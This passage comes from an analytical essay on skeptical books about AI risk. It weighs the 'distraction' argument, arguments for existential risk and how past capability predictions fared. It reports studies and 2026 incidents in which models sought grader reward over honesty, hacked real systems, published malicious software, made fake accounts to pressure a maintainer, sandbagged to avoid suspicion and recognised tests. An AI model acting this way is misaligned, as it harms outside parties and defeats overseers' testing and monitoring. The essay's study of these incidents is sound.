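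They divided the participants in each experiment into four groups. Three groups read five news headlines with their opening lines, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the style similar across topics. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

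The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings, compared with reading nothing.

| What participants rated | February or May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
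| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, so a few differences were bound to appear by chance. After they corrected for this, only the two increases in the top row and February's increase of 0.18 were statistically significant. The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe and, if anything, slightly more worried about present harms.

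Only the fall of 0.42 in May looks like distraction. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after the correction, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that June's result is still compatible with a fall of up to about 0.2 points, which is small on a ten-point scale.

Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read, but rated the impact of the two about equally. Anyone who took extinction literally would surely rate its impact far above that of biased software, so people may have used the scale loosely. This doubt makes the impact ratings, which contained the hint of distraction, the least informative part of the study.

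A short experiment also can't reproduce years of news coverage. People can rate two problems as equally serious and still talk about only one. The participants were members of the public on a paid survey site, not senators or newspaper editors. They answered long before the Hugging Face break-in and the warnings of autumn 2026. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research overview, concludes that the study is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on institutions' agendas, funding and regulation. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around harms researchers have already documented.

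### What lawmakers did with their time

Lawmakers who spend time on extinction have less time for problems such as false arrests, but Bender and Hanna's own example shows less displacement than they suggest. The Senate forum where Schumer asked for everyone's p(doom) was the eighth in a series, and earlier ones had covered subjects such as work, elections and privacy.

California offers a better test because in 2025 it passed a law aimed at severe risks, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The law requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Soon after Governor Gavin Newsom signed it, MultiState's *California Writes the Playbook for AI Regulation* (2025) counted ten more AI bills awaiting his decision.

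He signed several of them within weeks. According to O'Melveny's *California Continues its Push to Regulate AI* (2025), one requires companion chatbots to tell users that they are dealing with software. Others added protections against deepfake pornography and strengthened the position of people who sue over harm done by AI. One set of rules from California's regulators effectively lets people refuse automated decisions about loans, housing, education, jobs and healthcare, as MultiState explains. Another covers discrimination by AI in employment, according to MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others*.

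Newsom vetoed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have required employers to give written notice when they used AI in employment decisions. According to Williams and Tobin-Miyaji's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* (2025), it was one of six major technology bills he vetoed that year, all of which would have given Californians more protection.

The legislature found time to pass the bills Newsom vetoed, so a shortage of attention doesn't explain their failure. Critics might suspect that the law on severe risks gave him cover for these vetoes, but he had also vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill on severe risks, in 2024. He said it could burden companies and hinder innovation, and that it concentrated on the largest models and overlooked smaller ones that might do as much harm. Bills of both kinds also had to survive what Mithani (2025), in *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed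 Or Vetoed in 2025*, calls the "lobbying gauntlet". The industry's influence is a more likely obstacle to laws on present harms than talk of extinction is.

New York's legislature also dealt with both subjects in 2025. It passed the RAISE Act, which addresses severe risks, and required companion chatbots to remind users that they are not human. We can't tell from two states what lawmakers would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction, but there is no sign in either state that one kind of law displaced the other.

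Distraction is more plausible at international meetings, which are short and usually have one main theme. Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit emphasised existential risk. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) consider this normal for a global summit, since climate summits also prioritise warming over air pollution. That explains the choice of theme, but it doesn't show that other issues lost no attention.

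A House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned policymakers not to let them distract from immediate problems, though it did not rule out a catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports this warning but argues that the usual debate neglects poorer countries even when it covers immediate harms. It gives the example of Kenya, where misinformation was doing damage before LLMs existed.

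### Who gets the money

Whether fear of extinction takes money from research on present harms depends on what funders would otherwise have done with the money. Suppose a donor who fears rogue AI gives $10 million to research on controlling it. If she would otherwise have funded studies of biased hiring software, those studies have lost $10 million. If she would otherwise have bought malaria nets, the loss falls on people at risk of malaria. In that case, Becker's complaint about neglected global problems would be right, but the complaint about neglected AI harms would be wrong.

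The evidence on whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms is weak. Swoboda and colleagues rely on a 2023 article by Grunewald, which found that organisations working on AI ethics were still receiving funding and that public interest in the subject had held steady or grown. But those organisations might have grown faster without competition from AI safety, and the article can't cover how funders have behaved since.

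The same uncertainty applies to researchers. A doctoral student who studies whether AI systems deceive people has less time to study welfare software, but might otherwise have gone to work for an AI company. Some research is also relevant to both present harms and extinction. Research on why chatbots lie is useful to people worried about fraud or a takeover, so any comparison of totals would depend heavily on how people classified such work.

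### The argument taken apart

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument from several critics' essays and newspaper interviews, including a *Nature* editorial and remarks by Timnit Gebru.

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to concentrate on future AI.
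2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI does today.
3. So it distracts from the harms AI does today.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, so Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI did grow to nearly eight times its 2022 level, reaching $25.2 billion. But they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of existential risk, because its success both attracted investors and alarmed people. They add that executives have long dominated policy debates in many industries, usually by playing risks down, as tobacco companies did.

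These are good points about cause and effect, but others are weaker. Swoboda and colleagues argue that companies don't steer discussion towards the future, and point out that Google's chief executive called biased pictures from Gemini "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. But a company that reacts to an embarrassing failure may still prefer to talk about something else. Their reconstruction also makes the critics' task too hard by requiring them to establish four effects when any one could cause distraction.

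They conclude that the argument is "largely unsupported". Uuk's employer, the Future of Life Institute, has a stake in the question. The paper's evidence on legislation stops in 2024, but California's record in 2025 supports them on that point. They concede some distraction is possible, because the two concerns can call for different work. For example, someone worried about prejudice in a model may want to clean its training data, while someone worried about a takeover may expect that to achieve nothing.

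### Remedies that serve both concerns

In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price responds to the *Nature* editorial by asking why people shouldn't worry about both present harms and extinction. Marcus had reached a similar position that year. After Geoffrey Hinton left Google, Marcus wrote in *AI risks, short-term and long* that he and Hinton still disagreed about the technology but agreed that there were serious short-term and long-term risks.

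Some remedies address both kinds of harm. One of the California laws that O'Melveny lists stops developers and users of AI from escaping liability by arguing that the system acted on its own. That would help both a person defamed by a chatbot and a company hacked by runaway agents. Independent audits and transparency rules can also reveal discrimination and dangerous abilities, if the auditors look for both.

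Doctorow found some of this common ground in April 2026, when he shared a stage in Montreal with Yoshua Bengio. Bengio expects AI to become superhuman and runs LawZero, which aims to create an international consortium to build AI that is open, transparent and easy to audit. Doctorow doesn't share Bengio's fear, but he wants public alternatives to American technology with the same qualities.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that AI's effects on politics and society could worsen other existential risks, even without superintelligence. If so, work on present harms could also help reduce existential risk. But skeptics can use the same link to argue that extinction needs no special attention. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, for example, argues that researchers can reduce the danger by solving tangible problems, without governments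 making extinction a global priority.

Some remedies help with both present harms and extinction risk, but lawmakers who want to deal with both will usually need more than one law. A law that covers only the most advanced models would not have protected Robert Williams from face-recognition software in Detroit, and making a hiring program perfectly fair would not help predict whether an AI agent will break out of a test.

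### Hype that entrenches an industry

Talk about AI could also do harm without changing what anyone worries about. In *Deconstructing AI Hype*, Chowdhary, Zhang and Green (2026) examine companies' stories that AI is transformative, inevitable and urgently necessary. They think the real problem with these stories is that they entrench the industry, by which they mean that power and resources become concentrated in it, AI spreads rapidly, and the public loses its say over the technology's direction. Critics usually object instead that the stories are inaccurate.

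On this view, even an accurate claim can do damage. A company might correctly predict that AI will halve the cost of writing software, and a city might then rush to approve its data centre without asking residents. Warnings of extinction could do similar harm if they persuaded governments that only AI companies understood the danger. Surveys like those of Hoes and Gilardi would not show this, because people could keep worrying about deepfakes while losing any power to stop them.

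The argument that hype entrenches the AI industry fits some warnings much better than others. An executive who says that superintelligence is coming and that his company must build it first presents AI as inevitable. A campaigner who wants to ban superintelligence presents it as avoidable, and a ban would make the industry less entrenched. Companies can also gain power because their products sell, so critics would need to show how much of the entrenchment comes from hype.

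Chowdhary, Zhang and Green recommend what they call contestation, which means undermining the legitimacy of those who spread hype and building collective power to pursue other paths for AI. They don't think teaching people more about AI is the right answer. This criticism applies to the skeptical books, which devote much of their effort to teaching readers to spot false claims. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, similarly say that calling AI snake oil or a con "falls woefully short". The criticism applies less to Bender and Hanna than to most, since they also recommend collective bargaining and refusal.

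Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* that protests against "AI" in general can amplify hype, because such protests treat many different technologies as one powerful threat, which is how technology leaders like to present them. They favour better public understanding, accountability and new uses for existing regulation. The two approaches are easier to combine than either paper suggests. For example, nurses who object to a hospital's scheduling software need enough bargaining power to make managers listen, but they also need to know what the software does.

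## Which arguments for AI risk do the books answer?

How much lawmakers should do about the risk of extinction from AI depends on whether the argument for that risk is sound. The argument has several parts, and refuting one does not necessarily refute the others. Three of the seven books reply to it in passages a reader can look up: chapter 5 of *AI Snake Oil*, chapters 1 and 6 of *The AI Con*, and a discussion of superintelligence on page 149 of Doctorow's *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*.

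The table below relies on Understanding AI's summary of chapter 5, Bender and Hanna's first chapter, the quotations from their sixth in *"The AI Con" Con*, and the review *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety*. "Answered" means that the authors give a reason for rejecting the argument, whether or not it is a good one. "Mentioned" means that they raise the subject without answering the argument. "Absent" means that none of these four sources shows the authors discussing the argument, though they may discuss it elsewhere in the book.

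| Argument | *AI Snake Oil* | *The AI Con* | *The Reverse Centaur's Guide* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI is possible soon | Answered (ch. 5) | Answered (ch. 6) | Answered (p. 149) |
| A capable system could have almost any goal (orthogonality) | Answered in a later essay | Mentioned (ch. 6) | Absent |
| Most goals give reasons to seek power (instrumental convergence) | Mentioned (ch. 5) | Mentioned (ch. 1) | Absent |
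| Goals learned in training may differ from those intended | Mentioned (ch. 5) | Mentioned (ch. 6) | Absent |
| A system may behave well because it is being tested | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| AI could rapidly improve itself | Answered (ch. 5) | Absent | Absent |
| People could use AI to make or aim weapons | Answered (ch. 5) | Mentioned (ch. 1) | Mentioned in an interview |
| Competition pushes firms and states to take risks | Absent | Mentioned (ch. 1) | Mentioned |
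| People could lose influence gradually | Absent | Mentioned (ch. 1) | Mentioned throughout |
| Even a small chance of extinction justifies caution | Absent | Answered (ch. 1) | Answered in a separate essay |

The other four books mostly respond to the argument in the first row. Marcus and Davis, Larson and Becker all doubt that current methods lead to superhuman AI. Becker also objects to the idea of runaway self-improvement. *Taming Silicon Valley* is different because Marcus isn't trying to talk his readers out of worrying.

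### If superhuman AI arrives anyway

Bender, Hanna and Doctorow dispute the first row. If nobody can build the machine, its goals don't matter. Bender and Hanna write that there is no "solid evidence" that AI research is on a path to general intelligence, which they say nobody has clearly defined. Doctorow likens the prospect to a horse giving birth to a locomotive. These are forecasts about technology, and they don't address what would happen if they were wrong.

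The computer scientist Cal Newport made the same reply in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* in September 2026, after Anthropic employees warned that AI could kill billions of people. He wrote that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, and that it is "many, many key technical innovations away" if it is possible at all. One reader answered that the best models had gone from scoring below 2 percent on a hard reasoning test to mastering it within the year. Another thought that Newport's claim would have sounded more reasonable in 2024. Readers who rely on Newport's reply have to check it again with every new model, although a test score doesn't prove that superintelligence is near.

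Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends less on AI remaining limited. Their argument that people will have AI too, and their advice to secure laboratories and power stations, would still matter if AI became very capable.

A skeptic can also question the case for AI doom without relying on AI being weak. Kraus (2025) does this in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He asks how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would defeat humanity, and what would happen before the first superhuman system existed. The book tells the story of Sable, an AI that can solve the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most important open problem in mathematics. In the story, Sable's makers do no real safety testing, and no country has meaningful rules for AI. Kraus found it implausible that the world would still be so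 careless by the time AI was that capable.

Mathematicians using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. By then the leading companies were testing their models for dangerous behaviour, and California had a law on severe risks. AI has reached the mathematical ability described in the story without the complete negligence that the story also describes. This supports Kraus, although some of the year's worst incidents happened during the tests.

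Skeptics have one fair excuse for leaving rows unanswered, which is that safety advocates disagree about a great deal. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that they want to engage with critics who say their work will destroy the world, but find "no standard argument to respond to". Still, Bostrom's papers and Carlsmith's six premises were available to most of the skeptical writers. Yudkowsky and Soares list where each step of their case appears in their book in an online supplement, *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*. Chapter 3 covers AI's goals, chapters 4 and 5 explain why nobody would have intended them, and chapter 6 covers the means to kill everyone. Of the seven skeptical books, only Doctorow's came out late enough to answer Yudkowsky and Soares.

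### Would a clever machine take an order literally?

Many readers immediately object that Bostrom's paperclip machine, if it were clever enough to turn the Earth into factories, would surely understand that nobody wanted that. Marcus once made this objection, and Narayanan and Kapoor make a version of it in their later essay.

This objection works well against the paperclip story as people often tell it. In one retelling, from *The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment*, John asks his superintelligent AI, Mary, for as many paperclips as she can get. Mary takes him at his word, so she empties his bank account, builds factories, melts down the Eiffel Tower and kills everyone who might switch her off. According to the post, this story misleads readers about AI safety. Mary seems to have misunderstood John's English, which today's chatbots rarely do.

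The objection has a long history. In the forum debate *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a critic accused Yudkowsky and others of imagining an absurd machine that would insist on reading its instructions literally, even when it had overwhelming evidence that the resulting action defeated the purpose of those instructions.

Safety advocates answer that they worry about what a system wants, not what it understands. Wanting in this sense need not involve feelings. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win because it defends its pieces, sets traps and exploits whatever opportunities it finds. In Bostrom's version of the paperclip story, the machine's goal is to make paperclips. It has not misread an order, and it could know that its makers regret that goal.

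People are often in the same position. A salesman on commission may know exactly which pension would suit a customer and still sell her a different one. Explaining to him what she wants would not help. A reader debating the point at Understanding AI gave the example of a drug addict who carries out a complicated burglary to spend a week high, using skill that does nothing to improve the goal.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such a literal system would fail at simpler jobs first. This is better than the simple version of the argument because it is about which machines people would trust. It is probably right about a system that misunderstands its orders. But a system that understood its orders and had a different goal could do those jobs very well, since good work would earn it approval and more responsibility. Ordinary commercial testing would therefore remove systems that misunderstand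 their orders but might keep ones with different goals.

The objection is partly right, because chatbots now routinely interpret vague requests sensibly, which no machine could do when Bostrom was writing in 2003. Developers can therefore describe what they want in plain language, which removes one way for things to go wrong. They still need the system to act on that description, so the dispute is about what training teaches.

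### What training teaches a system to want

Yudkowsky and Soares say AI models are grown rather than crafted, because nobody writes their goals line by line. They argue that a mind "being trained to succeed" is "being trained to want". They also compare training with evolution, which selected people for having children but gave them a taste for ice cream.

Kraus points out that nobody supervised evolution. An engineer can stop training, check the model's progress, try it on clever test cases and change the process. This is an advantage as long as the tests reveal the model's goals, and there is now some evidence on whether they do.

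*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies an unwanted goal that a model may learn in training. During much of today's training, an automatic grader scores the model's work. Developers hope the model will learn to do the work well, but it may learn to aim for high scores instead. A model with either goal behaves the same way as long as the grader rewards the right things.

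To tell them apart, the researchers, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, gave copies of OpenAI's o3 false beliefs about what the grader rewarded. Some copies were taught that the grader rewarded finishing a task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and others were taught the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a task. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise.

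| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The later version was more dishonest than the earlier one when it expected the grader to reward dishonesty, and more honest when it expected the opposite. In some cases it noted the conflict in its written reasoning before doing what it expected the grader to reward.

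This is direct evidence that training can produce a goal its designers didn't intend, and that more training can strengthen that goal. It also fits the answer to the paperclip objection, since the model had learned what OpenAI's leaders supposedly wanted and often did something else.

The finding covers only versions of o3 without safety training, which were not the product customers used, and Højmark and colleagues restrict their claims to the kinds of coding task they tested. Seeking a high score is also very different from seeking to rule the world. A model that tries to satisfy its grader stays manageable while a competent grader is watching. The researchers worry about what it would do when nobody was grading it or the grader was easy to fool, and their experiment doesn't settle that.

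### Knowing about harm and doing it anyway

In 2026, the question arose outside the laboratory in two sets of incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission. Each happened during a test of hacking skill. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the tests were misconfigured and the models had access to the real internet.

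Anthropic at first treated these cases as operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. After closer study, it now identifies two faults in the models themselves. They were biased in their reasoning, reading the evidence in whatever way let them carry on, and they were reckless in pursuit of a task.

The company was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software where the public could install it. Fifteen outside systems installed it. When researchers replayed the episode with stronger hints that the environment was real, the model acknowledged more readily that it might hurt someone, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other models did somewhat better. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack,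 and it attacked much less often once the researchers added signs that it did not have permission.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident with Mythos 5 in July. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says nobody was harmed. This time the internet connection was deliberate. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, explains that the institute tests models under permissive conditions, with some safety filters off, to find out what they can do. Mythos 5 went beyond the test's limits in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

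Researchers at the institute then recreated the situation in a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar but weaker results in models from other companies.

The model could state the relevant fact about right and wrong but did not reliably act on it. This is the most useful finding here for judging the paperclip objection. A skeptic who expects understanding to bring restraint now has to explain these results.

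These cases are still far from evidence that AI will cause human extinction. The companies and the institute had asked the models to hack something, and the models kept trying to do it. In its four cases, Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between agents and no attempt to hide what had happened. It also searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found nothing else as serious. These are the company's findings about its own product, but METR has begun an independent investigation with wide access.

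The incidents are at best suggestive evidence for instrumental convergence. Mythos 5 looked for money and accounts that nobody had given it, because it needed them for its task. Bostrom predicted this kind of behaviour, but he also predicted that a system would go on gathering resources and resist shutdown. The model sought only what the next step required. Thorstad sees a gap in the argument between seeking what a task requires and continuing to gather resources and resist shutdown.

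Newport blames the companies' recklessness for this kind of trouble and expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". He has a point, because a correctly isolated test would have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents, as the company says. But people who buy an agent to handle their email or run their servers can't isolate it, because it has to connect to the outside world to do the work, so they depend on its behaviour.

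### Good behaviour under test

None of the three books in the table deals with the possibility that a system behaves well because it is being tested. Since 2026 that possibility has been hard to ignore, because developers rely largely on tests to decide whether to release a model.

If a restaurant's staff recognize the health inspector, a clean kitchen on the day of the visit shows that they can keep it clean, but is weak evidence of its condition on other days. Tests of an AI model can have the same problem even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone. It only needs to have learned that certain situations are graded.

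Højmark and colleagues collect several signs that models have learned this. In one case that Anthropic documented, a Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In another, a tool that reads a model's internal activity found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was taking a grader into account in about 5 percent of the training episodes sampled, although the model never wrote about one. Some models recognised the researchers' questions about graders as a test. One chose to side with users and explained that graders would reward this.

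In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. The newer models took those actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so nobody can be sure how they would act in a real case. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the improvement they saw after the British incident, which could come from better training or from greater awareness of being tested.

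A model's awareness of tests weakens the evidence that it has good intentions, though it doesn't show that the model has bad ones. This matters to skeptics as well as to safety advocates. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to fix badly controlled systems because customers won't buy them, and Marcus wants independent experts to test AI before release, but customers and experts can respond only to the behaviour they see.

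Skeptics can reply that developers don't have to rely on tests alone, because they can also watch systems as they work. Kraus suggests using cheap, fast models to read everything a more powerful one writes. When Anthropic tried its monitors on the records of its incidents, the ones that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. Another, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it classified the environment as simulated, based on that reasoning.

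### Competition, weapons and gradual loss

Two other neglected arguments don't require a machine with strange goals. The first is that competition can lead companies to release AI systems too early, even if they would all prefer to spend another year on safety. A company that waits alone loses customers and investors to its rivals, so none of them wait. The same reasoning applies to governments that fear a rival's army. Sane, well-informed people can therefore end up with an outcome worse than any of them wanted.

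Bender and Hanna come close to this subject when they describe how the founders of AI won military funding in the 1950s by appealing to the contest with the Soviet Union. They see the same tactics today. They also reject the idea of alignment because, they say, it assumes that AI development is inevitable. *"The AI Con" Con* replies that a government can plan for biological weapons without thinking them inevitable. That is correct, but Bender and Hanna are right that people can choose not to build something. Competition makes that choice hard for any one company, so it may take an agreement. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty under which governments would monitor most of the world's powerful AI chips. Newport adds that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do along the way.

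The other argument is gradual disempowerment, in which institutions hand one decision after another to AI and no machine has to seize power. Doctorow supplies some of the best evidence for this, though he doesn't present it as a route to catastrophe. According to *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety*, he cites a study in *The Lancet* in which the expertise of doctors who routinely used AI to help interpret colonoscopies declined.

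Some harsher examples come from war. Bender and Hanna describe The Gospel, a system that Israel's army used to multiply its targets in Gaza. Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, writes that the American military relied too heavily on AI when it chose targets in Iran, and bombed an elementary school, killing more than 100 children. He adds that Israeli officers said they felt absolved when they killed civilians because AI had selected the targets. All three writers use these examples to turn attention away from the apocalypse, though Grossman grants that existential risk "deserves some attention". But the examples also show people handing judgements about life and death to systems that nobody considers superintelligent. That falls well short of extinction, but it counts against the assumption that people will keep control of AI simply because they can.

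### A small chance of an enormous loss

A reader who doubts every step of the argument may still ask how doubtful it must be before it is safe to ignore. Kraus thinks Yudkowsky is far too confident, but writes that even a "small" chance of extinction is arguably too high.

The arithmetic behind this is simple. The expected loss from a danger is its probability multiplied by the harm it would do. About 8.3 billion people are alive today, so a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone has an expected loss of

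0.01 × 8,300,000,000 = 83,000,000 deaths.

Suppose a set of precautions costs $1 trillion and lowers the chance from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. They would save an expected 8.3 million lives, at about $120,000 each. American regulators routinely accept safety rules that cost several million dollars for each life saved, so the precautions would be a bargain by that standard. Counting people who might have been born later would make the case stronger.

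The 1 percent and 0.9 percent figures are both made up. If the same precautions lowered the chance of extinction by only one in a million, they would save an expected 8,300 lives at about $120 million each, and the money would do more good almost anywhere else. A government can't use the historical record to decide which figure is right. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from millions of houses, but nobody has a record of superintelligences. Bender and Hanna make this complaint about p(doom), and the figures in circulation support it. Yudkowsky once put a journalist's chance of being killed by AI at 99.5 percent, while a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 put the chance of extinction above 10 percent.

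Invented probabilities can also justify nearly anything. Someone could just as easily claim a 1 percent chance that delaying AI research will leave humanity without a cure for the next great plague, and the same formula would then justify going faster. If a policy depends on which disaster people happen to have imagined, the multiplication makes it look more rigorous than it is.

These are strong reasons to distrust a precise number, but they don't justify acting as if the risk were zero. A government that declines to estimate the risk still has to decide whether to act, and doing nothing makes sense only if the risk is very small or the precautions are useless. *"The AI Con" Con* reports that Bender and Hanna put the burden of proof on those who say the risk is real, because extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. That standard is reasonable for deciding what to believe but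 a poor guide to precautions, since people buy fire insurance without evidence that their house will burn down.

The objection therefore has more force against some policies than others. Isolating dangerous tests from the internet, reporting incidents and securing laboratories are small burdens compared with the harms they could prevent, so they are worth doing at almost any probability that people seriously defend. A worldwide halt to advanced AI would be a much larger burden, partly because it would delay whatever medicines and other benefits the technology would bring. Anyone who proposes a halt needs evidence about how capable systems behave, which is a better basis than a guessed probability multiplied by eight billion lives.

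## How have the books' claims about AI's abilities held up?

Several of the authors dismiss the danger from advanced AI because they think the technology is too weak, so their argument depends on whether they have judged AI's abilities correctly. The books and their authors' later writing contain three kinds of claim about those abilities. Some describe a system as it was when the author tried it. Others predict what AI will or won't do by a certain date. The boldest are claims that a method, or any computer, can't do something at all, and a single counterexample is enough to refute a claim of this kind.

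The table scores eleven claims as of December 2026. "Overtaken" means that AI has since done what the author said it couldn't, even if the claim was true at the time. Seven of the claims come from Marcus, partly because he often makes predictions that people can check, while authors who never give dates can't be wrong about timing.

| Author and date | Claim | Kind | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larson, 2021 | AI needs "a fundamental theory of abduction" | Can't be done | Overtaken in language processing |
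| Marcus, March 2022 | Deep learning is "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns" | Description | Overtaken |
| Marcus, 2022 | "In 2029, AI will not be able to" do three of five tasks | Dated prediction | Unsettled |
| Marcus, 2024 | No "human-superior AGI" by the end of 2025 | Dated prediction | Held up |
| Marcus, 2024 | ChatGPT thinks 1 kg of bricks weighs the same as 2 kg of feathers | Description | Overtaken |
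| Marcus, 2024 | AI is "seductive but unreliable" | Description | Held up |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024 | Predicting individual people's lives will probably never work | Can't be done | Held up so far |
| Marcus, on a 2025 forecast | AI's rapid progress in mathematics is "pure fantasy" | Dated prediction | Overtaken |
| Bender and Hanna, 2025 | Robotaxis need remote drivers | Description | Unsettled |
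| Bender and Hanna, 2025 | Language models mean nothing by what they write | Can't be done | Untestable |
| Marcus, November 2026 | It is "game over for the current AI bubble" | Description | Unsettled |

### Bricks, feathers and new games

Current chatbots correctly identify two kilograms of feathers as heavier than one kilogram of bricks. ChatGPT once got this wrong, and Marcus blamed the mistake on a familiar riddle. Today's correct answers don't prove him wrong about the cause, because developers train new models on text that includes published examples of old models' mistakes. A fairer test would use problems that can't have been in a model's training data.

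The ARC Prize Foundation designed *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) for this purpose. It tests systems on small games with unfamiliar rules and no instructions. When the test came out, people could solve every game, but the leading models scored below 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup, according to results collected by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Some of the gain may have come from developers preparing their models for this type of game during those eight months. Still, systems that learn the rules of new games as they play have largely overcome a weakness that Marcus and Davis used as part of their case in 2019, when they described a program that played *Breakout* badly once someone moved the paddle.

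### The wall

In March 2022 Marcus published his best-known essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, in Nautilus. OpenAI researchers had found that language models improved steadily as they grew and trained on more data. Marcus replied that the researchers had measured how well models predicted words, which isn't the same as comprehension, and that the trend might not last. He thought larger models were already faltering on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. In one of his examples, GPT-3 was given a story about a thirsty person who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, and it wrote that the person drinks the mixture and dies.

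Leading figures in AI ridiculed the essay. Sam Altman wrote, "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic", as Marcus recalled in Fortune (2025). In the same article, Marcus argued that he was starting to be proved right, since investors and others in the industry had been admitting since late 2024 that more data and computing power no longer brought the same gains. He has also told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to AGI.

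The sentence quoted in the table suggests the essay meant that AI was about to stop improving much, in which case it was wrong. If it meant that larger models alone won't produce AGI, nobody has tested the claim, because developers added other methods. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who has scored 18 months of forecasts, lists reinforcement learning, extra computing time for each answer, and software that lets models act as agents. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he finds that all of these still work, as does the original method of training on more text.

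Marcus was right to doubt that AI would soon replace radiologists. He began the essay with Geoffrey Hinton's advice in 2016 to stop training them. Hinton said it was obvious that deep learning would read scans better than radiologists within five years. Ten years later, radiologists are in short supply.

### The challenge to Elon Musk

In 2022 Musk said he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it, and in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider* he listed five things he predicted AI would not be able to do in 2029. Musk would win if AI did at least three of them. Marcus later added that a single system had to do all three. Other experts raised the stake to $500,000, but Musk had not replied when Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) wrote *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*.

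Marcus did better against another of Musk's forecasts. In 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Marcus writes in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that he offered to bet Musk $1 million against this, and that an investor offered to raise the bet to $10 million. The forecaster Jessica Taylor judged Musk's prediction "mostly false" in her yearly review, *2025 in AI predictions*.

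### The bet with Miles Brundage

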